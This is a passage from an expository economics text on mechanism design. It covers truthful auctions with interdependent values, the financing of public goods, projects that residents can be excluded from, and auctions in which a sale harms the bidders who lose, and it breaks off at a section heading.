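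### What is achievable without single crossing

Without single crossing, a truthful auction sometimes has to give the good to a bidder who doesn't value it most. Computer scientists measure the lost value by the approximation ratio. An auction has ratio α if, for every list of signals, the winner's expected value is at least 1/α of the highest value.

In the example with H, always selling to bidder 1 has a ratio of H/2, and always selling to bidder 2 has no finite ratio. Choosing the winner by a fair coin toss has a ratio of 2, and no truthful auction can guarantee a better one for every H. If a truthful auction sells to bidder 1 with probability q when bidder 1's signal is 0, it must sell to bidder 1 with probability at least q when that signal is 1, which leaves at most 1 − q for bidder 2. The auction therefore gets a fraction q of the highest value when the signal is 0 and, for very large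 H, at most about 1 − q when it is 1, and q and 1 − q cannot both exceed a half.

Choosing among n bidders at random has a ratio of n, which Eden and colleagues show is also the best possible without restrictions on the value functions. In their example, each signal is 0 or 1, and the good is worth 1 to a bidder if all the *other* bidders have signal 1. When only bidder i has signal 0, only i wants the good. Monotonicity requires i to win at least as often if its signal is 1 instead. Every bidder then has signal 1, and their winning probabilities add up to at most 1. The average bidder therefore wins with probability at most 1/n when it is the only one who wants the good.

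Better ratios are possible if we limit how badly single crossing fails. Eden and colleagues call values c-single-crossing if a bidder's signal raises any other bidder's value at most c times as fast as that bidder's own value. In the oil example, c is 1.5. Without lotteries, they achieve a ratio of c with two bidders and (n − 1)c with n bidders. These ratios are little help if v_2 = Hθ_1, because c is then H.

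The other approach is to assume diminishing returns, so that a rise in one bidder's signal adds less to values when the other signals are high. This assumption is called concavity in the 2018 paper and submodularity over signals in the later literature. The 2018 paper combines it with c-single-crossing to reach a ratio of 2c. In 2019 Eden and others dropped the single-crossing requirement and still reached a ratio of 4.

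The 2019 auction assigns each bidder to group A or group B by a coin toss, and only bidders in B can win. It estimates the value of each bidder in B from that bidder's own signal and the signals in A, with all other signals set to zero, and sells to the bidder with the highest estimate. The signal of a bidder in B affects only that bidder's estimate, so raising it never turns a win into a loss. In the example with H, bidder 2 wins when it is in B and bidder 1 is in A, which happens a quarter of the time. When θ_1 = 1, the auction therefore gets at least a quarter of H on average.

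Lu, Sun and Zhou (2022), in *Better Approximation for Interdependent SOS Valuations*, add a rule that rewards bidders for their contribution. Bidder i gets the good with probability equal to half the proportional difference between the highest value and what the highest value among the others would be if i's signal were zero. When θ_1 = 1, bidder 2 gets the good with probability ½(1 − 2/H), or almost a half. The contribution rule works well when one value is far above the rest, and the random grouping works better when the top two are close. A mechanism that uses the contribution rule about 21% of the time and an adjusted version of the grouping otherwise has a ratio of 3.315. *Auctions with Interdependence and SOS* (2021) proves that a ratio of 2 is possible when each signal can take only two values.

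| Assumption about values | Ratio achieved | Source |
|---|---|---|
| None | n | Eden and colleagues |
| c-single-crossing, two bidders | c | Eden and colleagues |
| c-single-crossing and diminishing returns | 2c | Eden and colleagues |
| Diminishing returns | 3.315 | Lu and colleagues |
| Diminishing returns, two possible signals | 2 | *Auctions with Interdependence and SOS* |

In March 2026, Loiseau and colleagues still listed 2 and 3.315 as the bounds for diminishing returns. Eden, Feldman and colleagues (2024) reach a ratio of 5 in *Private Interdependent Valuations*, where the value functions are also private. *Online Combinatorial Allocation with Interdependent Values* (2025) gives an algorithm with a ratio of 2e, about 5.4, for allocating several items to bidders who arrive in random order.

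Randomizing is much less useful to a buyer who wants the cheapest contractor than to a seller. A seller who picks the wrong bidder half the time loses at most half the value, but a buyer may pay many times the lowest cost. In an example from Loiseau and colleagues, Alice can renovate a house for 1 if it is in good condition and for 100 if it isn't, while Bob, who knows the condition, would rebuild it for 10 either way. If the house is in good condition, choosing at random costs 5.5 on average instead of 1, and this ratio grows without limit as Bob's cost rises.

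### A common value equal to the highest signal

Bergemann and colleagues study a good that is worth the same to everyone, namely the highest of the bidders' independent signals. Each signal might be the best use that one bidder has found for the good, with the winner free to adopt the best use anyone has found. Only the bidder with the highest signal affects the value, so ∂v/∂θ_i is 1 for that bidder and 0 for the rest. The virtual values are therefore

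v − (1 − F_i)/f_i for the bidder with the highest signal, and v for everybody else.

The seller seems to give up no rent by selling to anyone but the highest-signal bidder. Standard auctions always sell to that bidder, which in this model gives up the most rent.

Suppose two bidders have signals drawn uniformly from 0 to 100, and the good is worth the higher of the two, which averages 66.7. In a second-price auction each bidder bids its own signal, because winning reveals that the rival's signal was lower, and average revenue is 33.3. The seller can do better by offering the good to a randomly chosen bidder for 50. Even a bidder with signal 0 accepts, since the rival's signal averages 50. A bidder learns nothing about the rival's signal from being chosen, so there is no winner's curse.

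The seller can't go further and always sell to the bidder with the lower signal, even though the virtual values suggest this would earn the full 66.7, because that allocation isn't incentive compatible. Suppose the signals are 80 and 20. The bidder with signal 80 loses if it is honest, but by reporting 10 it would get a good worth 80 for at most 20. To prevent this lie, the seller would have to pay it at least 60 for reporting 80. A bidder whose signal really was 10 would then report 80 to collect the money. The payment identity accounts only for small lies, but here the seller must also prevent large ones.

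Bergemann and colleagues find the best auction by considering one class of large lies, in which a bidder reports a randomly drawn lower signal. With two uniform signals, the seller keeps the good if both are below 36.8. Otherwise, the seller draws a random reserve for the bidder with the higher signal, who gets the good if that signal exceeds the reserve. If it doesn't, the other bidder gets the good and pays the higher signal, which is exactly what the good is worth. When the signals are 80 and 20, the bidder with signal 80 wins 39% of the time.

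| Who gets the good | Average revenue |
|---|---|
| The higher signal | 33.3 |
| The higher signal, if it is at least 50 | 41.7 |
| Either bidder with equal probability | 50 |
| Either bidder with equal probability, if one signal is at least 33.3 | 51.9 |
| More often the lower signal, if the higher is at least 36.8 | 56.8 |

In the best auction, every type of bidder wins with the same overall probability, about 43%. Winning is good news for a bidder because it suggests that the rival's signal was high. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the posted price of 50 is optimal if the seller must always sell the good.

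The auction that earns 56.8 is interim but not ex post incentive compatible. A bidder with signal 80 who knew that the other bidder's signal was 60 would expect a profit of 7.2 from reporting truthfully, but 13.8 from reporting less than 60. The auction that earns 51.9 is ex post incentive compatible if the chosen bidder pays the larger of 33.3 and the other bidder's signal.

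## Public goods: one outcome shared by all

When a town builds a bridge, all the residents get it at once. The allocation rule is then a single function x(θ), the probability that the town builds when the reports are θ, and it appears in every resident's payoff:

θ_i x(θ) − p_i(θ).

Suppose values are private again, so residents differ only in how much they want the bridge. The payment identity keeps its form, but each resident now pays only for his or her own influence on the shared decision. In a large town, each resident has very little influence and therefore pays very little.

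### Paying for influence

The comparison between two types never used the fact that one bidder's win is another's loss. With the other reports fixed, it gives

p_i(θ) = θ_i x(θ) − ∫ x(s, θ_−i) ds − u_i(a_i), with s running from a_i to θ_i.

Monotonicity now requires that a higher report from any resident never make the town less likely to build. If the town uses no lotteries and the constant term is zero, then when the town builds, each resident pays their critical report, the lowest report with which the town would still have built. Xi and Xie (2021) call this the resident's pivotal value in *Strength in Numbers*.

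The bridge costs 80 and is worth 60 to one resident and 40 to the other. If they split the cost in proportion to their reported values, the first resident gains by underreporting. Under the identity, the first resident pays 80 − 40 = 40 and the second pays 80 − 60 = 20. Neither can lower their own price by lying, but the town collects only 60, which is 20 less than the bridge costs.

The shortfall arises because a resident pays only for the increase in the probability of building that comes from their own report. In the running auction example, a bidder who reports 0 never wins, so a winning bidder's report accounts for their whole chance of winning, and they pay for all of it. A resident who reports 0 may still get the bridge. Suppose the town builds with probability 0.90 if a resident reports 0 and 0.92 if the same resident reports 100. Assuming that type 0 pays nothing, a resident of type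 100 has an expected benefit of 92 but pays at most 100 × 0.02 = 2, and keeps the remaining benefit, at least 90, as information rent.

### Adding up virtual values

Now let a private company decide whether to build, at a cost of C. Averaging the payments over types works as it did for the auction, and the company's expected profit is

E[(Σ φ_i(θ_i) − C) x(θ)] − Σ U_i(a_i).

Because one bridge serves everybody, the company adds up everyone's virtual values and builds when the sum is at least C, whereas an auctioneer picks the bidder with the highest virtual value. Regularity again makes the company's rule monotone. Schmitz (1997), in *Monopolistic Provision of Excludable Public Goods under Private Information*, credits the result to Güth and Hellwig (1986) and Rafael Rob (1989). Güth and Hellwig's *The Private Supply of a Public Good* studies what happens to welfare when a profit-maximising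 monopolist supplies a public good, and Rob's paper is about settling pollution claims.

The sum includes negative virtual values. If two residents' types are uniform on 0 to 1, their virtual values are 2θ − 1, so types 0.9 and 0.3 contribute 0.8 and −0.4, for a total of 0.4. The company would therefore turn down a bridge that costs 0.5, although the residents together value it at 1.2.

### Two residents and a bridge that costs 1

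Suppose the two types, θ_1 and θ_2, are independent and uniform on 0 to 1, and the bridge costs 1. Building is efficient whenever S = θ_1 + θ_2 is at least 1.

A resident who reports s gets the bridge if the other's type is at least 1 − s, which has probability s. With X_i(s) = s and a constant term of zero, the identity gives

P_i(θ_i) = θ_i² − θ_i²/2 = θ_i²/2,

which averages 1/6. The two residents together pay 1/3 on average. The town builds half the time, so its expected cost is 1/2, and it has an expected deficit of 1/6.

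Charging each resident the part of the cost that the other's value doesn't cover gives the same deficit. If the town builds, resident 1 pays 1 − θ_2 and resident 2 pays 1 − θ_1, for a total of 2 − S. The town is short by S − 1, the bridge's net benefit. With types 0.8 and 0.6, the payments are 0.4 and 0.2, and the town is short by 0.4. Each resident's rent is θ_i − (1 − θ_j) = S − 1, the whole net benefit, so the town needs an equal amount of outside money to give it to both.

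To break even, the town has to build less often. Suppose it builds when S is at least t, for some t between 1 and 2. This happens with probability (2 − t)²/2, and S then averages (2 + 2t)/3. Since the virtual values add up to 2S − 2, the expected budget balance is

[(2 − t)²/2] × [2(2 + 2t)/3 − 2 − 1] = (2 − t)²(4t − 5)/6.

At t = 1 this is −1/6, as before. It reaches zero at t = 1.25 and is highest at t = 1.5, where the virtual values add up to the cost.

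| The town builds if S is at least | Probability of building | Expected payments | Expected budget balance | Expected surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (efficient) | 0.500 | 0.333 | −0.167 | 0.167 |
| 1.25 (best rule that breaks even) | 0.281 | 0.281 | 0 | 0.141 |
| 1.5 (most profitable) | 0.125 | 0.167 | 0.042 | 0.083 |

No other kind of rule does better than a threshold of 1.25 while breaking even. To see why, give each unit of the budget balance a weight λ and add it to the surplus. The town should then build whenever

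(S − 1) + λ(2S − 3) ≥ 0,

which is a threshold on S for any λ. The budget balances at λ = 0.5, when the threshold is 1.25. Economists call this the second-best rule. It builds only a little more than half as often as the efficient rule but keeps 84% of the surplus, because the bridges it gives up are the ones that were barely worth building.

With critical reports as payments, the second-best rule balances the budget only on average. Types 0.7 and 0.6 pay 1.20 in total, but two residents of type 1 pay only 0.50. Many towns could not accept such a shortfall. Norman (2002), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions*, notes that if honesty only has to be optimal at the interim stage, any rule that covers its cost on average can be given other payments that cover it every time. In this example, each resident can pay half the cost plus a third of the difference between their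 own report and the other's. Types 0.7 and 0.6 then pay about 0.53 and 0.47. Each resident's expected payment is the same as under critical reports, as the identity requires.

### Clarke–Groves payments and the constant term

Edward Clarke in 1971 and Theodore Groves in 1973 proposed payments that make honesty a dominant strategy when the decision is efficient. If the town builds, resident i pays the cost minus what everybody else reports. The town may also add an amount h_i(θ_−i) that depends only on the others' reports:

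p_i(θ) = x(θ)(C − Σ θ_j) + h_i(θ_−i), summing over the other residents.

This is the ex post payment identity for the efficient rule, and h_i adjusts the constant term. In the example, h_i = 0 gives the charge of 1 − θ_j. By revenue equivalence, any other incentive-compatible scheme that implements the efficient rule would charge the same amounts on average, up to a constant for each resident.

The town could therefore close the deficit only through the constant terms, for example by charging each resident an extra 1/12 whether or not it builds. Residents would still do best to report honestly, but a resident of type 0 would lose 1/12, and every type below about 0.41 would do better to stay out.

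Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found payments that balance the budget exactly for every pair of reports. If the town builds, each resident pays half the cost. Each resident i also receives a bonus from the other resident, j, equal to j's average net benefit given i's report. That net benefit is θ_j − 1/2 if the town builds and zero otherwise, so the bonus for a report of θ_i is θ_i(1 − θ_i)/2. A resident's own expected net benefit plus this bonus equals the expected total surplus, so each resident wants the town to make the efficient decision.

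With types 0.8 and 0.6, the bonuses are 0.08 and 0.12, so the residents pay 0.54 and 0.46. With types 0.5 and 0.2, the town does not build, but the second resident still pays the first 0.045. A resident of type θ_i pays θ_i²/2 + 1/12 on average over the other's type. The d'Aspremont–Gérard-Varet payments therefore include the same extra 1/12 as the flat charge, so the same 41% of residents would refuse to take part if they could.

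Asking residents to sign up before they learn their types can solve the problem, because each then expects a payoff of 1/6 − 1/12 = 1/12 from the scheme and would agree to it. Goldluecke and Schmitz (2018) make this point about pollution agreements, where the parties reach the efficient outcome if they sign the contract before they receive their private information. A town may be in this position if it adopts its rules decades before anybody proposes a particular bridge, but not if it asks residents to approve the rules and the bridge together.

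### Why large groups build less

The gap between the efficient rule and the rules a town can afford becomes much wider with more residents. Suppose a project costs 0.4 per resident and types are still uniform on 0 to 1. The average resident values the project at 0.5, so in a large town it is almost always worth building.

| Residents | Efficient rule builds | Best rule that breaks even builds | Most profitable rule builds |
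|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68% | 40.5% | 18% |
| 10 | 86% | 3.4% | 1.3% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | less than one time in a billion | less than one time in a billion |

This happens because the average virtual value always equals the lowest possible type, here zero. In a large town, the virtual values therefore add up to about zero per resident, and a sum of 0.4 per resident is extremely rare. A public-spirited town does no better than a profit-maximising company, because if it built even 10% of the time, the virtual values in those cases would still average close to zero and the payments could not cover the cost.

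One report among thousands almost never changes the decision, so a resident who values the project at 0.9 can report 0.1, pay the amount charged for that report, and run almost no risk of losing the project. The town can prevent this only by charging almost the same amount for both reports, and a resident who values the project at 0 will pay nothing.

Rob's paper reached this conclusion for a firm that must compensate residents before it can pollute. If the plant will almost certainly go ahead whatever one resident says, each resident has reason to claim the greatest possible harm. The firm must then pay every resident as if they had suffered that harm, and may abandon a plant whose profits exceed the actual damage.

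*Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) proved the result for any yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's agreement. Agents may gain or lose from a yes, so the public project is one such decision if we subtract each resident's share of the cost from their value. As the number of agents grows, the probability of an efficient yes goes to zero. Mailath and Postlewaite present this as a challenge to the Coase theorem, the claim that people who can bargain freely will reach an efficient outcome.

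Applied to the town, the result needs several assumptions:

- Types are independent. Xi and Xie point out that a designer who knows exactly how types are correlated can reach efficiency without a deficit.
- Anyone may refuse to take part after learning their type, and the town has no outside money.
- The cost per resident stays above the lowest possible type. If every resident valued the project at 0.4 or more, the town could simply charge everyone 0.4.

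The last assumption also requires the total cost to grow with the population. This is plausible for a sewer system, which has to reach every house, but much less so for a lighthouse. According to Xi and Xie, Martin Hellwig showed in 2003 that if the cost is fixed, the second-best rule becomes efficient as the population grows. They put the boundary between the two results at a cost that grows like the square root of the number of residents.

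The square root appears because the sum of the virtual values averages zero, but its typical size grows in proportion to √n. A town can collect money by building only when this sum is high. With uniform types, the most it can collect on average is about 0.23√n. For 10,000 residents, who together value the project at about 5,000, this is only 23, which is far too little for a project that costs 4,000 but enough for one that costs 5. If the town builds the cheaper project whenever the reports add up to at least 4,957, it builds 93% of the time and collects about 7.5 on average, which covers the expected cost of 4.7.

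Xi and Xie propose rules of this kind, which build when the total of the reports is not too far below its expected value. The designer needs to know only the average type, whereas the second-best rule requires the whole distribution of types. These rules lose some efficiency in small towns, where the reports may add up to much less than expected even though the project is worth building.

### Excluding people, or making them pay

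Norman's reply to the large-numbers result is that people can be excluded from many shared goods. A town can keep people out of a swimming pool, for example, even though admitting one more visitor costs almost nothing. Each resident i then has a separate allocation x_i, the probability that the town builds the pool and admits i. A resident's report that barely affects whether the pool is built can still affect whether that resident may swim in it, so the identity again allows the town to charge for admission.

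A profit-maximising owner now excludes residents with negative virtual values and adds up only the positive ones. In the earlier example with types 0.9 and 0.3 and a cost of 0.5, the owner builds for the first resident alone, who pays the critical report of 0.75. The owner excludes the second resident, although admitting that person would cost nothing. Exclusion makes no difference when the cost is 1, because a resident's virtual value is at most 1, so the owner cannot profit by building for one resident alone.

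In a large town, the most an owner can raise per resident is the revenue from the best posted price. For uniform types, this price is 0.50, which half the residents accept, so it raises 0.25 per resident. Norman proves that the probability of building goes to one if the cost per resident is below this amount, and to zero if it is above. A pool that costs 0.2 per resident therefore gets built, but the project that costs 0.4 does not, even with exclusion.

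Norman also proves that in a large town, a fixed admission fee does almost as well as the best mechanism. To cover a cost of 0.2, the town needs a fee of about 0.28, which 72% of residents accept.

| How the town or owner provides the pool | Share admitted | Surplus per resident |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient, with outside money | 100% | 0.30 |
| Lowest fee that covers the cost, 0.28 | 72% | 0.26 |
| Most profitable fee, 0.50 | 50% | 0.175 |
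| Voluntary payments without exclusion | none | almost 0 |

Schmitz had compared the two cases for a profit-maximising owner and concluded that the collapse is caused by the inability to exclude, rather than by many people being able to use the good at once. This seems right, and it fits the shared goods that private firms sell, such as subscription television and software. Norman draws from it an efficiency argument for copyright, since without a legal right to exclude, producers of recorded music are back in the case where nobody pays.

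The town must be able to keep its promise to exclude people. Once it has collected the money and built the pool, a well-meaning council would like to let everyone in, and residents who expect this won't pay. Norman suggests that the problem is less serious when users pay as they go, as on a toll road.

The other response is to drop the requirement that everyone agree. If 10,000 residents vote on a project that costs each of them 0.4, about 60% have types above 0.4 and vote for it. The project that voluntary payments could never finance now passes almost every time, and the other 40% pay more than it is worth to them. In the identity, the constant term, which is type 0's utility, falls from 0 to −0.4. *Mechanism Design by a Politician* (2024) studies an agenda-setter who proposes a level of the public good and a list of contributions, and needs the votes of only some of the agents. The coalition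 supporting the agenda-setter's best proposal may include low and high types but leave out some in between.

Compulsion is probably more realistic for sewers and national defence, because excluding a resident from them would be too expensive. But participation constraints also protect residents. A government that can impose a charge of 0.4 on people who don't want the project could impose a larger one and keep the difference.

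### When residents also learn from one another

A resident may know something about the bridge that matters to everybody, such as how the ground behaves in a flood. Values and the outcome are then both shared. For a single project, the ex post identity for interdependent values still holds, with the shared x in place of x_i. So if the town builds, a resident pays what the bridge would have been worth to them at their critical report. The table again uses two signals that are uniform on 0 to 1, with the cost adjusted so that building is efficient exactly when S is at least 1.

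| Value to resident i | Cost | Surplus if the town builds | Payment by resident i | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ_i | 1 | S − 1 | 1 − θ_j | S − 1 |
| θ_i + 0.5θ_j | 1.5 | 1.5(S − 1) | 1 − 0.5θ_j | 0.5(S − 1) |
| θ_i + θ_j | 2 | 2(S − 1) | 1 | 0 |

Each resident keeps a rent of S − 1 in every row, because the rent depends only on how the resident's own signal affects their own value. The surplus, however, grows as the other resident's signal becomes more important. In the last row, the residents agree on what the bridge is worth and therefore on when to build it. Each pays half the cost, and neither has a reason to lie. Interdependent values made auctions harder to design, but here they remove the conflict that caused the deficit.

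If a deficit remains, the town again has to give up some projects. Yang and Yang (2025), in *Multidimensional Monotonicity and Economic Applications*, find the best ex post mechanism for one project when the budget must balance on average and signals may be correlated. The town combines the signals into a score. It builds the project if the score is above a high threshold, builds it with a fixed probability if the score is between a low threshold and the high one, and abandons it otherwise. Correlation between the signals affects the score and the thresholds, but one budget constraint never requires more than two thresholds.

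#### Choosing among several projects

*Interdependent Public Projects* (Cohen, Feldman and colleagues, 2022) models a town's choice among several projects and ignores construction costs. Each resident has one signal, which may affect the value of each project differently. In the main example, the projects are a bridge, a library and a train station.

| Project | Value to resident 1 | Value to resident 2 |
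|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 3θ_2 | θ_2 |
| Library | θ_1/2 + θ_2 | θ_1 + θ_2/2 |
| Station | 2θ_1 | 0 |

Suppose θ_2 = 1. The bridge has the highest total value if θ_1 is below 5/3, the library if it is between 5/3 and 3, and the station if it is above 3. Under the payment identity, when resident 1's report rises past either threshold, resident 1's payment changes by the difference between the two projects' values to resident 1 at that threshold.

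At θ_1 = 5/3, the town's choice switches from the bridge, worth 3 to resident 1, to the library, worth 11/6, so the payment falls by 7/6. At θ_1 = 3, it switches from the library, worth 2.5, to the station, worth 6, so the payment rises by 3.5. If resident 1 pays nothing for the bridge, they therefore receive 7/6 for the library and pay 7/3 for the station. The subsidy for the library is necessary because a resident with a signal of 2 values the bridge at 3 and the library at 2, and would otherwise report a signal below 5/3 to get the bridge.

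These payments work because, as resident 1's signal rises, the town moves to projects whose value to resident 1 is more sensitive to that signal, with slopes of 0, 0.5 and 2. Cohen and colleagues show that this condition, a generalisation of single crossing, is necessary and sufficient for honest reporting when a resident's signal affects the value of every project through the same function, up to a scale and a constant that can differ between projects. The town can then always choose the project with the highest total value if the slopes of the total values are in the same order as those of the resident's own values. Here the total values have slopes of 0, 1.5 and 2, so the orders match for resident 1.

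If the orders differ, the guarantees are much weaker than in auctions. Choosing one of m projects at random has an approximation ratio of m, and Cohen and colleagues prove that no lottery over truthful rules can guarantee a better ratio. Their proof uses values that are linear in the signals, which satisfy the assumption of diminishing returns, so that assumption doesn't help here, although it allows a ratio below 4 in auctions.

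Suppose there are two residents and three projects, A, B and C. Each resident has a signal of 0 or 1. A higher signal slightly raises that resident's own value for all three projects, most for A and least for C. The other resident's signal can have a very large effect on that value.

- If both signals are 0, only A has any value.
- If resident 2's signal rises to 1, B becomes vastly more valuable to resident 1.
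- If resident 1's signal then rises to 1 as well, C becomes vastly more valuable still to resident 2.

The town would like to move from A to B to C, but a truthful rule cannot move from A towards C when a resident's signal rises, because that resident's own value for the later projects is less sensitive to the signal. A rule without lotteries can therefore choose the best project in at most one of the three situations. In at least one situation, a lottery over such rules chooses the best project with probability at most 1/3, and the other projects are worth almost nothing by comparison.

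The random-grouping method avoided this problem in auctions because the bidders it barred from winning had nothing to gain from lying. Nobody is in that position if everyone will use the bridge. For projects that residents can be kept out of, Cohen and colleagues adapt the method by barring a random group of residents from every project, and recover a ratio of 4. Their proof requires that a resident's own signal add a separate amount to each value and that the other signals have diminishing returns. The group must be barred from every project because someone shut out of the library but allowed to use the station might still misreport to get the station.

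The ratio of 4 concerns only the total value of the chosen project. Cohen and colleagues leave open whether a truthful mechanism can also raise enough money to pay for the project. They also leave open whether lotteries that make honesty optimal only on average could beat a random choice without excluding anybody.

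## When a sale affects those who do not get the good

Everyone in the town could use the bridge. Selling a licence to one of two competing firms also affects both, but it harms the firm that doesn't get it, even if that firm stayed out of the auction. Jehiel and colleagues (1996) work out how a seller can profit from this harm, even without selling.

### The same rent and a lower constant term

Return to two bidders with types uniform on 0 to 100, and suppose that each loses 30 if the other wins. Both bidders and the seller know this figure, so only θ_i is private. If the seller keeps the good, neither bidder loses anything. Let Y_i(r) be the probability that the rival wins when bidder i reports r. An honest bidder's payoff is then

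U_i(θ_i) = θ_i X_i(θ_i) − 30 Y_i(θ_i) − P_i(θ_i).

A bidder who imitates another type also takes on that type's chance of seeing the rival win, so the harm cancels when we compare the two types. The information rent is still the area under X_i, and the payment identity becomes

P_i(θ_i) = θ_i X_i(θ_i) − 30 Y_i(θ_i) − ∫ X_i(s) ds − U_i(0).

The harm is part of the benefit, but it matters most for the constant term, U_i(0). In an ordinary auction, the seller cannot lower U_i(0) below zero, because a bidder who stays out gets zero. Here the seller can announce that if one bidder stays out, the other will get the good for free. Staying out then yields −30 for every type, so the seller can lower U_i(0) to −30. With two bidders, the seller has no harsher threat, because it can't take money from an absent bidder or force the good on it.

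Averaging the payments over types gives

expected revenue = E[Σ (φ_i(θ_i) − 30) x_i(θ)] + 60.

The 60 comes from the two constant terms. The seller subtracts 30 from the winner's virtual value because a bidder who expects to suffer from a sale will pay that much less to take part. The index for a sale is therefore 2θ_i − 130, and the seller sells to the bidder with the higher type if that type is at least 65. Without the harm, the threshold would be 50.

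With ex post payments, a winner pays 30 plus its critical report, which is the larger of 65 and the rival's report. A loser pays nothing if the rival wins and 30 if the seller keeps the good.

| Types | Who gets the good | Bidder 1 pays | Bidder 2 pays | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 40 | Seller | 30 | 30 | −30 and −30 |
| 80 and 40 | Bidder 1 | 95 | 0 | −15 and −30 |
| 90 and 80 | Bidder 1 | 110 | 0 | −20 and −30 |

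Both types are below 65 with probability 0.4225, and the seller then collects 60. Exactly one is above 65 with probability 0.455, and the price is then 95. Both are above 65 with probability 0.1225, and the price then averages 106.7. Expected revenue is 25.4 + 43.2 + 13.1, or about 81.6, compared with 41.7 when a sale harms nobody. A seller who never sold would still collect 60, so the option to sell adds 21.6.

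This leaves every type of bidder worse off than if the seller had nothing to sell. A bidder of type 100 has an information rent of 28.9, so its expected payoff is −1.1, and lower types do worse.

### Being paid not to sell

As the harm grows, the seller sells less often and earns more.

| Harm to the loser | Lowest report that can win | Probability of a sale | Constant terms | Added by selling | Expected revenue |
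|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 75% | 0 | 41.7 | 41.7 |
| 30 | 65 | 58% | 60 | 21.6 | 81.6 |
| 60 | 80 | 36% | 120 | 7.5 | 127.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 0% | 200 | 0 | 200 |

In the last row, the seller keeps the good and charges each bidder 100 for not giving it to the other. Jehiel and colleagues interpret Ukraine's disarmament this way. The United States gave Ukraine about $900 million in 1994, partly as general economic aid and partly for dismantling weapons, and Russia apparently canceled debts of a similar size. They also cite China, which agreed not to sell two types of missile to Arab countries in return for the United States lifting an embargo on satellite exports.

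If the seller knows every value and every harm, it charges each buyer for avoiding the outcome that buyer fears most, and it sells only if some buyer's value exceeds the total harm to the others, which is efficient. With private values, the seller again sells too rarely. When the harm is 30, a sale benefits the two firms together whenever the higher type is above 30, but the seller does not sell if that type is between 30 and 65.

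### What an ordinary auction already collects

In a plain second-price auction without a reserve, part of the threat is automatic, because if one bidder stays out, the rival wins and pays nothing. In the example, each bidder bids θ_i + 30, because winning both brings the good and prevents the harm. Revenue averages 33.3 + 30 = 63.3. Figueroa and Skreta (2007), in *The Role of Outside Options in Auction Design*, give an extreme historical case. When Rome's praetorian guard auctioned the title of emperor, the bidders reportedly bid far too much because they expected the winner to have the losers killed.

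A reserve price weakens this fear. Jehiel and Moldovanu show in their 2005 survey that with a constant harm, types below the reserve don't compete, while types above it bid their value plus the harm. So with a reserve of 65, nobody bids between 65 and 95. A bidder of type 0 now expects to lose only 0.35 × 30 = 10.5, because the seller often keeps the good. Revenue falls to 42.6, and in this example any reserve above zero lowers revenue.

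The seller can recover the lost revenue by combining the reserve of 65 with an entry fee of 19.5 and the threat against anyone who refuses to pay it. The two fees add 39 to the 42.6, bringing revenue back to 81.6.

### When the threat is not credible

To carry out the threat, the seller must give away a good that it could offer to the remaining bidder for 50, earning 25 on average. Bidders may doubt that the seller would do this. If they do, the seller can collect less through the constant terms, but the best allocation rule doesn't change because the outside option is still the same for every type.

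| What the seller does if one bidder stays out | Outside option | Best expected revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the good to the other bidder | −30 | 81.6 |
| Offers it to the other bidder for 50 | −15 | 51.6 |
| Keeps it | 0 | 21.6 |

The last figure is about half of what the seller would earn if a sale harmed nobody, because a seller who cannot use a buyer's fear of a sale to someone else has to compensate the loser for the harm the sale does.

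Sometimes the way a sale is organised makes the threat believable. Figueroa and Skreta report that German advertising slots during the football World Cup were sold by category, with some open only to breweries. A brewery that stayed out knew that a competitor would get the slot. *Selling Information in Competitive Environments* (2022) shows that a seller of information can also make such a threat. If one firm refuses to buy, the seller advises that firm's rivals in the way that hurts the firm most. The firm can still adjust its behaviour in the market, so its outside option is the payoff from its best response to better-informed rivals.

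The seller must also keep the promise not to sell. After collecting 30 each from types 60 and 40, the seller still owns something that both of them want. Skreta (2013), in *Optimal Auction Design under Non-Commitment*, observes that unsold houses, used cars and works of art usually reappear in later auctions. Bidders who expect a later sale won't pay much for a promise to withhold the good. Ukraine could make its promise credible by destroying the weapons, but a patent holder can't destroy an invention as easily.

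### Boycotts and resale

If both bidders stayed out and the seller kept the good, each would get zero, which is more than any type can expect from the auction. But without side payments or penalties, the bidders could not sustain this boycott, because one who broke it would get the good for free. Jehiel and colleagues prove a similar result for their mechanism with known values, in which taking part is a dominant strategy.

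Side payments make collusion harder to prevent. For any allocation the seller could implement, the buyers have an agreement that would leave them all better off, unless one buyer's value is very large. But if the seller anticipates a particular agreement, it can use a mechanism that tempts some members to break it. The paper considers it plausible that the United States and Russia could have colluded, but finds it hard to imagine the United States paying potential buyers in the Middle East not to buy.

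Buyers also find it harder to organise collusion when they harm one another. Caillaud and Jehiel (1998), in *Collusion in Auctions with Externalities*, study buyers who know the harm but not one another's values. For intermediate levels of harm, the seller's best auction leads the colluding buyers to an outcome that is inefficient even for them.

A bidder may gain by staying out if it can rely on someone else to prevent the harm, and Jehiel and Moldovanu (1996) show in *Strategic nonparticipation* that buyers can benefit from committing to do so. Suppose two incumbents have no use for a licence, an entrant would pay 50 for it, and entry would cost each incumbent 80. In a second-price auction, either incumbent would pay 50 to keep the entrant out, but each prefers that the other pay. A seller who can threaten to license the entrant avoids this problem by charging each incumbent 80 and keeping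 the licence, for a total of 160.

Resale can weaken the threat as well. Suppose a bidder of type 80 stays out and the seller gives the good to a rival of type 60. The rival would resell for anything above 90, its own value plus the harm it would suffer, and the absent bidder would pay up to 110. If they agreed on 95, the absent bidder would end up with −15 instead of −30.

Jehiel and Moldovanu (1999), in *Resale Markets and the Assignment of Property Rights*, find that when owners can keep reselling but cannot commit to future actions, the first owner's identity doesn't affect who finally uses the good. The outcome may still be inefficient, because a seller and a buyer can make a deal without the firms it harms. A threat to give the good to one particular rival is probably much weaker in such a market. Governments that sold spectrum licences forbade their resale.

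### If bidders know more about the harm than the seller

The seller's payments depend on the harm as well as on the reports. Suppose the seller assumes a harm of 30 when it is really 20. An honest bidder of type 85 who meets a rival of type 80 wins, pays 110 and ends up with −25. By reporting 60 and letting the rival win, the bidder would have lost only 20. The lowest types would not take part, since they lose 20 by staying out and 26.5 on average by taking part.

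The seller could ask about the harm, but what it can learn depends on whether bidders know the harm they would cause or the harm they would suffer.

#### The harm a winner causes

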